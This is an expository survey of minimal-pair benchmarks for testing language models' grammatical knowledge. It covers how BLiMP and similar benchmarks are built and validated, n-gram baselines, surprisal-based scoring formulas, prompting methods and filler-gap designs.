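BLiMP is the best-known collection of pairs made from templates. Linguists wrote a pattern for each of 67 sets, and a program filled in each pattern 1,000 times from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries, giving 67,000 pairs on 12 phenomena. Each entry has labels, such as whether a noun is animate or what kind of object a verb takes, so the program mostly produces sensible combinations. The two sentences of a pair have the same number of vocabulary entries and differ in at most one. "Visit" and "drop by" each count as one entry, so the number of words occasionally differs, but the longer sentence is the grammatical one about half the time.

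Templates let researchers repeat the same contrast with hundreds of different words, so a peculiarity of one verb hardly affects the result. Warstadt and colleagues built complementary sets wherever they could, with one set changing the noun ("that chair", "that chairs") and another changing the determiner ("that chair", "those chair").

The 1,000 pairs in a set have nearly the same structure with different words, so they provide little evidence of whether a model handles that phenomenon in other structures. The equal-length requirement also excluded most kinds of ellipsis, because leaving words out shortens a sentence. Despite the labels, the program sometimes produces strange sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers".

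Warstadt and colleagues argue that implausible sentences are not a problem, because the grammatical and ungrammatical versions are equally implausible. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that implausibility could interact with the grammatical contrast, and cite evidence that it affects people's judgements even when they choose between two sentences. They recommend a collection of examples from a linguistics journal and a textbook, with eight plausible handwritten sentences for each of 519 sentence types.

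Writing pairs by hand suits phenomena that are hard to express in a template, and languages that have no labelled vocabulary. McGiff, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Irish-BLiMP*, had fluent speakers write 1,020 pairs from grammar books, ten for each grammatical feature. They rejected templates because these can produce trivial or wrong sentences and miss unusual cases. They also chose not to generate pairs with language models, whose Irish was too weak.

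With ten pairs per feature, however, each pair changes the score by ten percentage points. Handwritten pairs also contain mistakes. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) discarded 20 of the 528 test items in *BLiMP-RO*, a Romanian benchmark, after native speakers had already judged them. Some contained a flaw such as a second agreement error, and others had no consistent right answer.

Researchers can also start from a real sentence and introduce an error. Linzen and colleagues did this by changing verb endings in Wikipedia sentences. *TatBLiMP* (Saetov and Gaynullin, 2026) extends the method to 16 phenomena in Tatar, a Turkic language that builds much of its grammar from suffixes. Most of its 1,248 pairs differ by one morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word. For example, a Tatar noun stays singular after a number, so "five book" is correct, and adding the plural suffix creates an error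 that follows the Russian and English pattern. The changed word is always a real Tatar word, so a model cannot pass just by rejecting strings it has never seen.

Real text provides natural sentences and plausible errors, but it is hard to find enough of it. Saetov and Gaynullin report that about 26% of the correct sentences in their pairs are attested, 32% are adapted by hand from a Turkish benchmark, and 42% are their own compositions from attested vocabulary, although their abstract describes all of them as attested in Tatar literature. Attested sentences are also riskier than invented ones because a model trained on the same books could give the correct sentence a low surprisal from memory.

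Changing a morpheme can reintroduce two confounds, a difference in length and a form that is correct in every pair. In the pairs with numbers, the wrong sentence always has the extra suffix, so a model that favours shorter strings would pass. Saetov and Gaynullin therefore also report scores adjusted for length. They require every word to exist, which rules out tests of vowel harmony, the matching of vowels between a word and its suffixes, because breaking harmony creates a non-word. They consider this the benchmark's main limitation, because native speakers notice harmony before anything else in the language.

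### Do people agree with the labels?

A pair is useful only if speakers of the language agree on which sentence is acceptable. Warstadt and colleagues took five pairs from each BLiMP set and asked 20 people per pair to choose the more acceptable sentence. The majority choice matched BLiMP's label on 96.4% of pairs, while individual judgements matched it 88.6% of the time. The majority figure is higher because careless or idiosyncratic individuals are outvoted. If 14 of 20 people choose the labelled sentence, for example, the pair counts as a full match in the majority figure but as 70% agreement in the individual one.

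A set entered BLiMP only if the majority judgement matched the labels on at least four of the five pairs tested, and two sets failed. People judged only about 0.5% of the 67,000 pairs, so this checks the templates more than the individual pairs. Some sets passed with weak support. In one, the labels favoured "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" over "Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain", but individual judgements matched the labels only 61% of the time. GPT-2 scored 35% on that set, and it is hard to tell how much of this is a failure of the model.

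In small benchmarks, native speakers can check every pair. At least 50 native speakers judged each Romanian item, choosing the intended sentence in 96% of trials when the other was ungrammatical. Popa and colleagues also counterbalanced the order, showing the intended sentence first in half of the trials so that a habit of choosing the first option would not raise accuracy. Three Irish speakers each judged all 1,020 Irish pairs and averaged 90.1% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for the best model. A native speaker approved every Tatar pair, but Saetov and Gaynullin have not yet collected independent ratings.

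### Language models as judges

Recruiting human judges takes time and money, and for some languages they are hard to find, so a language model is an appealing substitute. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this substitution on 348 BLiMP pairs with about 20 human judgements each and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 each. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each went through all the pairs twice, once choosing the more natural sentence and once rating every sentence separately from 1 to 5. Each model counted as a separate validator for each task, and a majority vote of the three models' choices served as a seventh. A validator flagged a pair if it chose the sentence labelled wrong or, in the rating task, did not rate the sentence labelled correct higher.

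Nearly all BLiMP labels are right, so a validator that never objects will agree with nearly all of them. The models that chose between sentences agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people, but they caught few of the pairs with doubtful labels. In 19 pairs, at most half of the people had chosen the sentence labelled right. A single human judge caught 47% of these pairs on average, while the models caught 9% to 20%. None of the seven validators flagged the pair "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", although half of the people had rejected its label.

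Tang and Qu then tested how deleting the flagged pairs would affect a benchmark. They scored ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, looking first at pairs whose labels people supported. They used Gemini's ratings as the main filter, a choice they had registered before scoring any of these models. Accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged pairs than on the others (95% confidence interval 15.8 to 22.1), and it was lower in all 70 combinations of model and validator. Deleting every flagged pair raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs left it unchanged.

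The filter removed 426 French pairs, including 341 whose labels people had supported. Another French pair contrasted "copinages" with the borrowed English word "plugs" in the same sentence. Of the human judges, 92% chose "copinages", but six of the seven validators flagged the pair and only two of the ten models got it right. Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models make the same mistakes because they learn from similar text. Their data show that the flags and the errors coincide, but don't establish the cause.

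Tang and Qu also checked whether an objection from any judge, human or model, marks a hard pair. Pairs that one person flagged were 13.7 points harder for the models, and pairs that a majority of three people flagged were 21.7 points harder. All seven validators flagged harder pairs than the single person did. Those that rated sentences flagged pairs about as hard as the three-person majority did, and those that chose between sentences flagged harder pairs still.

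In a repeat on 756 Dutch pairs, with the procedure fixed in advance, the gap was 13.4 points and deleting the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points. The difference between the validators and a single human rater on these pairs was mostly too small to be certain. Filtering by model gave the same average accuracy as filtering by people on the English and Dutch pairs, but 3.4 points more on the French pairs. The evidence that models pick out pairs that are hard for other models is therefore strong, but how much this inflates accuracy depends on the benchmark. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed under any filter.

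Tang and Qu acknowledge that 19 pairs are too few to determine how well models can replace human judges on BLiMP, that the French judges often disagreed with one another, and that people may reject a label because of dialect, not because it is wrong. They did not test models with more than 9 billion parameters. They recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them.

Pairs written by one model may also be easier for other models. Popa and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 generate 6,000 more Romanian pairs and kept the 5,942 that human annotators accepted. Four pretrained models scored 82% to 92% on the handwritten items and 90% to 95% on the generated pairs. Most of the small models the team trained from scratch did no better on the generated pairs. We would expect this if large models' sentences are easy for other large models, but the generated pairs could also be simpler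 for other reasons.

### Common words and rare words

Most benchmarks use common words, so a model that scores well on them may do worse on rare ones. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds all 67 BLiMP sets three times, each time taking the nouns, verbs and adjectives from a different frequency band. The bands don't apply to names or to function words such as "the" and "these". One pair with common words is "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". One with rare words is "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist".

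The frequencies are on the Zipf scale, where each additional point means ten times as many occurrences and a value of 3 means about one occurrence per million words. The table gives average results for seven models that had no further training as chatbots. The surprisal differences are in the paper's logarithmic units.

| Band | Zipf range | Uses per million words | Accuracy | Average surprisal difference |
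|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3.5–5.5 | 3 to 320 | 77.5% | 2.70 |
| Rare | 2.4–3.2 | 0.25 to 1.6 | 76.9% | 2.67 |
| Very rare | 1.2–2.2 | 0.016 to 0.16 | 76.0% | 2.62 |

From the most common words to the rarest, the average log-probability per word fell by 2.58, or about 20 units over an eight-word sentence. The difference between right and wrong sentences shrank by less than 0.1. Rare words lowered the log-probability of both sentences in a pair by nearly the same amount, as expected if the pair's shared content cancels.

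Accuracy changed more in some individual sets than the small average drop suggests. In one set on passives, it fell from 80% to 66%. To prefer "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" to "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman", a model has to know that "loll" takes no object, and it has seen the verb too rarely to learn this. Accuracy on agreement across a distracting noun in a relative clause rose from 66% to 75%. With common words, as in "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" makes the model more likely to prefer the wrong verb, and this effect is weaker when the noun is rarer than "sergeants".

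Models split rare words into more pieces, so sentences in the very rare band averaged 14 pieces, compared with fewer than 10 in the common band. White and Arase therefore compared only pairs with nearly equal numbers of pieces. Accuracy still fell, by 2.4 points instead of 1.5, but only about a third of the pairs met this condition.

Rare words also made the pairs harder for people. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 sets, eight of which White and Arase had picked because models got worse on them. In those eight, when the judges could decide, they chose correctly 98% of the time with common words and 88% with very rare ones. They could not decide in 16% of cases with common words and 33% with very rare ones, often because they did not know a word. When White and Arase asked models directly whether a sentence was acceptable, accuracy on these sets fell by 6.7 points. Keeping only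 the pairs whose label at least two judges supported reduced the drop to 4.2 points, so unclear pairs explain part of it.

The experiment also bears on the dispute about odd word combinations such as "running around glaciers". White and Arase looked up combinations such as a verb and its object in a large collection of American English. Of the combinations in BLiMP itself, 9% never occurred in the collection, compared with 86% in the very rare band, yet average accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 76.0%. Within the same set and frequency band, accuracy was 75.8% for the quarter of pairs with the least familiar combinations and 78.0% for the quarter with the most familiar. Odd combinations lower accuracy only a little on average, which favours Warstadt and colleagues' view. However, the frequencies come from general word counts, not the models' own training data, and some sets had too few rare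 verbs or adjectives to fill their band.

### What a simple n-gram model can solve

An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts of word sequences in a body of text. A 5-gram model uses the previous four words and falls back on shorter sequences when the five-word sequence is too rare in that text. It does not represent subjects or clauses. If it does well on a set of pairs, short word sequences are enough to distinguish the correct sentences from the incorrect ones, so a neural network's success on that set is not evidence that it has learned anything more.

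The 5-gram model of Warstadt and colleagues, built from 3.1 billion words of news text, scored 61% on BLiMP, while GPT-2 scored 82%. The 5-gram model got 88% on one set of pairs like "that grocery store" and "that grocery stores", but 50% on a similar set with an adjective in between ("those lucky guys"). Across such sets, adding an adjective lowered the 5-gram model's score by about 35 points and the neural networks' scores by 3 to 5. Only the sets with an adjective show that the networks can do something the 5-gram model cannot.

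An average can also hide a bias. On the pairs that test the choice between "that" and a question word, the 5-gram model scored 83% when "that" was right and 18% when it was wrong. These average about 50%, which looks like guessing but reflects a strong preference for "that".

The amount of training text matters when comparing n-gram models with neural networks. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same child-directed speech as BabyBERTa, a small neural network. One counted words and the other counted parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. At least one beat BabyBERTa on 23 of the 67 BLiMP sets and 11 of the 23 Zorro sets. BabyBERTa still had the higher average on Zorro, 79% against 63% for the word-based model.

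Handwritten pairs can have this problem too. On the collection of journal and textbook examples that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend, a model that saw three words at a time did about as well as BabyBERTa, once they adjusted its scores for word frequency. Models of the same kind scored 55% to 62% on the handwritten Romanian items. Marvin and Linzen's n-gram model was not at chance on words like "ever", which need a negative or similar context, so they concluded that the pairs contained cues unrelated to syntax. On *BLiMPPI* (2026), a benchmark devoted to such words in several languages, n-gram models averaged 63%.

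A score well below 50% is also useful, because it means that the nearby words favor the wrong answer. In "The key to the cabinets is", the word "key" is just inside a 5-gram model's window, but the whole sequence is so rare that the model will probably fall back on "cabinets are". In "The key to the old cabinets is", "key" is outside the window. On BLiMP's sets with a distracting noun, the 5-gram model scored far below chance, while all three neural networks scored above it, so short sequences cannot explain how the networks chose the right verb. The noun still affected GPT-2 and the LSTM, which scored 22 and 20 points lower than on sets without a distracting noun.

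## Turning word probabilities into a score

To compare the two sentences of a pair, a researcher must first combine the surprisals of each sentence's parts into one score. Several formulas do this, and the choice of formula sometimes changes which sentence scores better.

### The main scores

A language model works with tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The simplest score for a sentence s with n tokens is its total surprisal S(s), the sum of the surprisals of all its tokens.

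Mean surprisal is the total divided by the number of tokens, S(s) / n. The surprisal of the critical region is the sum over the tokens in that region only. To correct for word frequency as well as length, researchers often use the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR(s) = (U(s) − S(s)) / n

U(s) is the sentence's total surprisal under a model that uses only the frequency of each token. SLOR is therefore the average number of bits per token by which context reduces surprisal, and a higher value is better. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) also uses PenLP, a compromise between the total and the mean. PenLP divides the total by ((5 + n) / 6)^0.8, which grows more slowly than n.

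Suppose sentence A has 5 tokens and a total surprisal of 30 bits, sentence B has 6 tokens and a total surprisal of 33 bits, and each token would have a surprisal of 10 bits based on its frequency alone.

| Score | A | B | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 30 | 33 | A |
| Mean surprisal | 6 | 5.5 | B |
| PenLP, as a surprisal | 19.9 | 20.3 | A |
| SLOR (higher is better) | 4 | 4.5 | B |

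An extra token can only raise total surprisal, but it lowers the mean if its surprisal is below the average of the other tokens. For example, if sentence A averages more than 3 bits per token and B is A with one more 3-bit token, B has the higher total and the lower mean. When two sentences have the same number of tokens, the total, the mean and PenLP rank them the same way.

Total surprisal suits minimal pairs best in principle, because in the theory of message and error, the probability of the message cancels only when we subtract one total from the other. Suppose a correct sentence has 5 tokens, its incorrect counterpart has 6, and the error adds 10 bits. With a common message, the totals might be 20 and 30 bits, so the means are 4 and 5 bits per token and the correct sentence has the lower mean. With an unusual message, the totals might be 70 and 80 bits, so the means are 14 and 13.3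 and the incorrect sentence has the lower mean, although the error still adds 10 bits.

Results from Ide and colleagues support using the total. They tested six models on BLiMP and six on CLiMP, a Chinese benchmark with 16 sets of 1,000 pairs. The total was more accurate than the mean in all twelve cases, by 2 to 3 percentage points in English and 9 to 11 in Chinese.

The surprisal of the critical region is suitable when the error appears at one particular word and the two sentences are identical before it. Gallagher (2025), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Transformers via Treebank Querying*, advises against sentence-level probabilities and scores only the word under test, but warns that an apparent error there may turn out to be correct once the sentence continues. "These cabinet" looks like an agreement error, but "these cabinet doors" is fine. The surprisal at "cabinet" then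 understates the error's effect, part of which appears at the next word. Scoring the whole sentence avoids this problem.

Mean surprisal and SLOR are meant for comparing unrelated sentences of different lengths rather than minimal pairs, for example to see whether a model's scores correlate with people's ratings.

### Words in pieces

If a model splits "antagonize" into "antagon" (14 bits) and "ize" (0.5 bits), the word has a surprisal of 14.5 bits. The second piece adds little because it is almost entirely predictable from the first.

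Splitting a word into several tokens doesn't distort a sentence's total surprisal, but it changes the mean per token. A sentence with a total of 30 bits over 5 tokens has a mean of 6 bits. If another model splits one of the words in two and the total stays at 30, the mean drops to 5, although the sentence is no more predictable. Rare words split most, as in the FreqBLiMP sentences.

Splitting can also distort the surprisal of a region, because researchers define regions by letters and words while the model has probabilities only for tokens. In *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024) propose converting the model's probabilities over tokens into probabilities over characters. The probability that the next three letters are "lau", for example, is the combined probability of all the token sequences that begin with those letters.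 There are too many of these sequences to add up exactly, so they use an approximation, which lets researchers estimate the surprisal of any stretch of text, wherever the tokens begin and end.

Researchers still have to decide where a word ends. In many models, a token can include the space before a word but not the space after it, which matters for a pair like "The woman laughs" and "The woman laugh". Suppose the model splits "laughs" into "laugh" and "s". After "The woman", it gives "laugh" a probability of 1/64, which is 6 bits of surprisal, and then gives "s" a probability of 1/2, which is 1 bit. The correct verb has a surprisal of 7 bits and the incorrect one 6, so the difference (incorrect minus correct) is −1 bit.

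This comparison is unfair because "laugh" could still become "laughs" or "laughed". If the model assigns a probability of only 1/64 to the word ending after "laugh", the ending adds 6 bits and brings the wrong verb's surprisal to 12 bits. The ending after "laughs" is almost certain and adds almost nothing. The surprisal difference is now about 5 bits, in the predicted direction.

Oh and Schuler (2024) and Pimentel and Meister (2024) argue that a word's surprisal should include the space after it. Giulianelli and colleagues argue instead that the choice is an empirical question about what best predicts reading. They point out that eye-tracking researchers traditionally assign the space before a word to that word, and that a reader who sees one word at a time knows there is a space on both sides. When they tested different stretches of text on four eye-tracking datasets, the whole word with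 one of its spaces was rarely the best predictor. In one dataset, the surprisal of a word's first three characters better predicted whether readers would skip it.

Minimal pairs are a simpler case because the aim is to compare two finished words, not to predict a reader's eye movements. If one form is the beginning of the other, the scored region has to include whatever shows that the word has ended, or the shorter form will get the higher probability regardless of grammar. Scoring the whole sentence, including the full stop, does this automatically.

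### Models that fill in blanks

Some models, such as BERT, learn by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. They don't make a left-to-right sequence of predictions that can be multiplied to give a sentence's probability. If the error depends on one word, a researcher can hide that word and compare the probabilities of the two forms, as *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) explains. For "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is".

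Scoring a whole sentence requires hiding each token in turn and adding up the results:

pseudo-surprisal(s) = Σ −log₂ P(tᵢ | all the other tokens)

When a model predicts each token from all the others, adding up the token surprisals does not give the surprisal of the sentence, because information shared between tokens is counted twice. In "San Francisco", each word makes the other nearly certain, so their total surprisal is close to zero, even in a sentence where a mention of the city is unexpected.

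When a word splits into several tokens and the scoring method hides one token at a time, the remaining pieces make the hidden one easier to guess, which makes rare words look too probable. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) proposed also hiding the later pieces of the same word, so that the model predicts "antagon" without seeing "ize". Popa and colleagues use this version for the masked model RoBERT in their Romanian benchmark.

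A pseudo-surprisal also can't measure how unexpected a word is given only the words before it, because the model's prediction uses the words after it too. This makes it a poor counterpart to reading time, though it can still show which of two sentences the model scores as more likely.

### Correcting for length and frequency

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2017) collected people's ratings of sentences and tested which formula best turned a model's probabilities into similar ratings. SLOR worked best for the n-gram models and simple recurrent networks of the time. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a 2020 follow-up found that PenLP worked better for the models it tested.

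Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, questioned whether one formula can suit every model. SLOR gives token frequency exactly the same weight as the model's own surprisal, and it assumes that dividing by length removes the effect of length. They replaced these assumptions with two numbers, β and γ, which they estimated separately for each model from human ratings:

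score(s) = (β × U(s) − S(s) + γ) / n

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this score is SLOR. They fitted it to ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* for models with 14 million to 30 billion parameters, always testing on held-out sentences. The new score matched the ratings better than SLOR did for every model. In two of the larger models, the correlation rose by 0.17, which closed 46% of the gap between SLOR and the agreement between two groups of people (0.86).

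The fitted values show that SLOR corrects too much for both token frequency and sentence length. β was below 1 in every model, so token frequency should get less weight than SLOR gives it, and β was generally lower in larger models. Tjuatja and colleagues explain this trend by showing that larger models are better at predicting rare words from context. The name of a chemical is rare in general but not in a chemistry paper, so a model that uses the context needs less correction for the word's rarity. γ, which accounted for most of the improvement, was positive in every model, so dividing by length favours long sentences too much. If γ is 10, it adds 2 to the score of a 5-token sentence but only 0.5 to that of a 20-token sentence.

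This is good evidence against using SLOR unchanged to compare unrelated English sentences, but it doesn't show that minimal pairs need the new formula. Tjuatja and colleagues note that researchers can control length and frequency when they write the pairs. Estimating β and γ also requires human ratings, which few languages have in large numbers, and the values may change with more varied sentences.

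Corrections matter when the sentences of a pair differ in length. Popa and colleagues cite studies showing that length and frequency adjustments can change results, including one of Chinese pairs by Liu and colleagues (2026). The table shows how large the changes can be in Popa and colleagues' own Romanian data. It gives accuracy on the same 508 handwritten items under four scores. The first three rows are for small models that the team trained on 10 million words of video captions.

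| Model | Total | Per token | Per word | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.2% | 73.4% | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-BERT, left to right | 67.3% | 76.9% | 65.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-BERT, filling in blanks | 79.1% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| RoGPT2 (pretrained) | 93.9% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| RoBERT (pretrained, masked) | 92.5% | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |

Dividing the total log probability by the number of tokens raises the small GPT-2's accuracy by 10 points and lowers RoGPT2's by 7. RoGPT2 scores higher than RoBERT with the total and lower with SLOR, but both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-BERT was trained both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks. Filling in blanks instead of predicting the next token raises its accuracy by 12 points with the total but only 2 with SLOR.

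A score that gives higher accuracy isn't necessarily better. Dividing by the number of tokens favours the sentence with more tokens, so it will raise accuracy if the right sentences tend to have more. That may be what happened with the small models, since dividing by words did not help them. Ide and colleagues measured this bias by correlating a model's success on a pair with how many more tokens the right sentence had. The total did worse when the right sentence had more tokens (a correlation of −0.12 in English and −0.14 in Chinese). PenLP did better in those cases (0.09 and 0.18), so it overcorrected.

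The safest approach is to choose the score before seeing any results and to check whether the conclusion holds for pairs with equal numbers of tokens. SLOR is also often hard to compute properly because U(s) should come from the model's training data, which many developers do not publish. Ide and colleagues left SLOR out for this reason. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated the frequencies for one family of models by having the largest model generate 100,000 texts. Popa and colleagues used Wikipedia and web pages for the pretrained models.

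No correction for length or frequency can help with pairs made of the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?", because both are the same or nearly the same in the two sentences. In Ide and colleagues' tests, models averaged 72% accuracy on such sets and 88% on the others, while people scored 83% and 90%. Ide and colleagues suspect that the models are insensitive to word order, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models that Leivada and colleagues tested reacted strongly to "a glass of water cold". The same-word sets may simply test harder constructions, since people find them harder too.

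### What accuracy hides

The average surprisal difference can show that a model's preference is weakening before the preference reverses, and that one phenomenon has a much stronger effect than another. Accuracy cannot show either because it ignores the size of the difference.

Gallagher warns that a few extreme pairs can distort the average. If nine pairs have a difference of −0.5 bits and one has 20, the average is +1.55 bits but accuracy is 10%. Reporting the median alongside the average would show the effect of extreme pairs. Gallagher also considers the average better suited to studying a single model than to comparing models.

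Gallagher adds a measure of how certain the model is at the critical word. It uses entropy, the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next, and divides it by the highest possible value:

certainty = 1 − H / log₂ V

Here H is the average entropy over the test items and V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. With 65,536 tokens the highest possible entropy is 16 bits, so an average entropy of 4 bits gives a certainty of 0.75. Gallagher argues that certainty is informative about the model's grammatical ability. But a high value isn't evidence that the model has learned the rule, because entropy at the verb depends heavily on how many verbs would make sense there, and a model can be very certain of a word that is neither of the two under test.

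Katz (2026) suggests in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that the size of the difference may also serve as a confidence measure, but calls this an open question.

### Asking the model instead

Hu and Levy (2023) compared measuring a model's probabilities with asking it directly, which seems simpler with a chatbot, and concluded that prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three models whether sentences were grammatical and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a tendency to say yes. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that the models' probabilities do align with human judgements on key constructions.

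Ide and colleagues, who object that Hu and Levy tried only basic prompts, compared nine methods. Two ask the model for a judgment, and another adds an instruction to the ordinary probability score. The table shows average accuracy on BLiMP for two of their models, each with and without further training to follow instructions.

| Method | Llama-3 | Llama-3-Instruct | Qwen2 | Qwen2-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
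| Total surprisal | 79.6% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Total surprisal after an introduction | 84.4% | 83.5% | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Choosing sentence A or B | 77.4% | 81.9% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 73.6% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

The introduction was a line such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", placed before each sentence. This method was more accurate than the plain total for all twelve combinations of model and language. The line itself adds the same surprisal to both sentences, so the gain must come from its effect on the words that follow.

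Choosing between A and B did worse than the plain total in nine of the twelve cases, which agrees with Hu and Levy. This was partly because models tended to prefer one of the letters.

The last method prompts the model about each sentence separately and picks the sentence with the higher probability of "Yes" relative to "No". A general bias towards "Yes" affects both sentences and largely cancels, just as a general preference for one verb form cancels in a counterbalanced item. This method was also nearly unaffected by differences in token length. It did better than the plain total for five of six models in English but worse for five of six in Chinese, so which method works better depends on the language and the model.

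Combining the last method with the introduction method gave 90.2% on BLiMP with Qwen2. This is 1.6 points above the 88.6% for individual human judgements, which Ide and colleagues use as the human score, but below the majority figure of 96.4%. More recent models do better when asked directly to choose between two sentences, as the three validators in Tang and Qu's study did.

Katz similarly combines prompting with measuring surprisal for tasks outside grammar, such as detecting figurative language. The prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 5, and he compares the surprisal of each possible answer instead of letting the model write one. He argues that this takes less compute than generating text and avoids explanations that the model may have made up after the fact. However, an answer's probability can be divided among several spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so counting only one understates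 it. The same problem applies to "Yes" and "No".

The plain surprisal difference is the more direct measure of whether a cue affects a model's predictions, because an answer to a prompt also depends on how well the model understands the instruction and what it has learned about the word "grammatical". Prompting is more useful for finding out how well a model can judge sentences when asked.

Calculating total surprisal requires the model's probability for every token in a sentence that the researcher supplies. Some commercial services return only the text that the model generates, so researchers can question those models but cannot calculate a surprisal difference for them. For this reason, most minimal-pair studies use models whose weights are public.

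## Crossed designs and the filler-gap dispute

The pairs discussed so far mostly contrast two forms of the same word, such as "laugh" and "laughs". Some constructions offer no such pair, because the grammatical sentence leaves out a word that the ungrammatical one includes. Testing them takes four sentences instead of two, and linguists disagree about how to interpret the four surprisals.

### Fillers and gaps

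In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the object of "with" is "who", which appears at the start of the clause instead of after "with". Linguists call "who" the filler, the empty position after "with" the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. Roughly, a filler and a gap each require the other. Asterisks mark the ungrammatical sentences among the four possibilities below.

| | Gap | No gap |
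|---|---|---|
| Filler | I know who you talked with yesterday | *I know who you talked with Mary yesterday |
| No filler | *I know that you talked with yesterday | I know that you talked with Mary yesterday |

The critical words in the top row are "yesterday" and "Mary", so the row isn't a true minimal pair. The two words differ in frequency, and a model may assign one a higher probability after "talked with" regardless of what came earlier. A model insensitive to "who" could pass or fail because of these differences alone.

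A crossed design varies two properties independently, here the filler and the gap. Let the gap preference be the surprisal of the continuation without a gap minus the surprisal of the continuation with one, S("Mary") − S("yesterday"). Let b be the model's general preference for "yesterday" in this position, and f the number of bits that the filler adds to it. Then

with "who": b + f
with "that": b
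difference in differences: f

If b is −6 and f is 4, the gap preference is −2 with "who" and −6 with "that". After "who", the model still gives the ungrammatical "Mary" more probability than the gap. But the difference in differences is 4 bits, so the odds of the gap over "Mary" are 16 times as high after "who" as after "that". As with counterbalancing, the baseline cancels only if it is the same in both contexts.

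### Comparing the same words in two contexts

The table can also be read by columns, which avoids comparing different words at all. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, a 2018 paper, looked for cases where an earlier question word lowers the surprisal at a gap. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, turned this into two comparisons:

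- "Yesterday" should be less surprising in "I know what the lion devoured yesterday" than in "I know that the lion devoured yesterday".
- "The gazelle" should be more surprising in "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday" than in "I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday".

The verb must require an object, since "I know that the lion ate yesterday" is grammatical. The second prediction is weaker than the first. "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle" could still end in "with", which would supply a gap, so "the gazelle" is not yet an error. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have learned the dependency without showing this effect.

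The two column effects add up to the difference in differences:

[S(no gap, filler) − S(gap, filler)] − [S(no gap, no filler) − S(gap, no filler)]
= [S(no gap, filler) − S(no gap, no filler)] + [S(gap, no filler) − S(gap, filler)]

Wilcox and colleagues nevertheless plot the two effects separately, because a combined figure can hide the absence of one of them. An earlier experiment by Futrell and colleagues provides an example. A sentence that begins "As the doctor studied the textbook" needs a main clause, so they crossed the presence of "as" with the presence of a main clause in 23 items. "As" lowered the surprisal of the main clause in all four networks, but it raised the surprisal of ending the sentence without one in only two. The LSTM trained on about 800 million words lacked the second effect, so its combined score could be positive because of the first alone.

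In the basic filler-gap test, Wilcox and colleagues used 63 sentences with gaps in subject position, in object position and after a preposition. GPT-2, GPT-3 and two LSTMs all showed the expected interaction between filler and gap, but a 5-gram model did not. In one LSTM, the filler reduced surprisal after a subject gap by about 4 bits.

They then turned to islands, which are structures that cannot contain the gap for a filler outside them. "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour last night" is grammatical, although the filler is far from its gap. "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured last night" is not, because the gap is inside a relative clause attached to "the lion". If a model has learned this constraint, "what" should affect its expectations much less inside the island than outside. The neural networks showed this reduction for most of the island types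 tested.

Chowdhury and Zamparelli earlier found that a network gave low probability to questions that violate islands, but also to comparable yes-no questions, which contain no gap. They concluded that the network was responding to complexity and word position. Wilcox and colleagues reply that whole-sentence probability cannot separate these influences, but comparing identical words in matched contexts can. This answers the objection for the basic dependency but only partly for islands, because a complicated structure could weaken a model's expectation of a gap even if the model has not learned that gaps are forbidden there.

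### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Islands matter to linguists because of Noam Chomsky's argument about innate knowledge. The argument, as set out in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026), is that children reliably learn the correct rule even though the sentences they hear are too few and too ambiguous to rule out the many alternatives. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this, so children must have linguistic biases that guide them.

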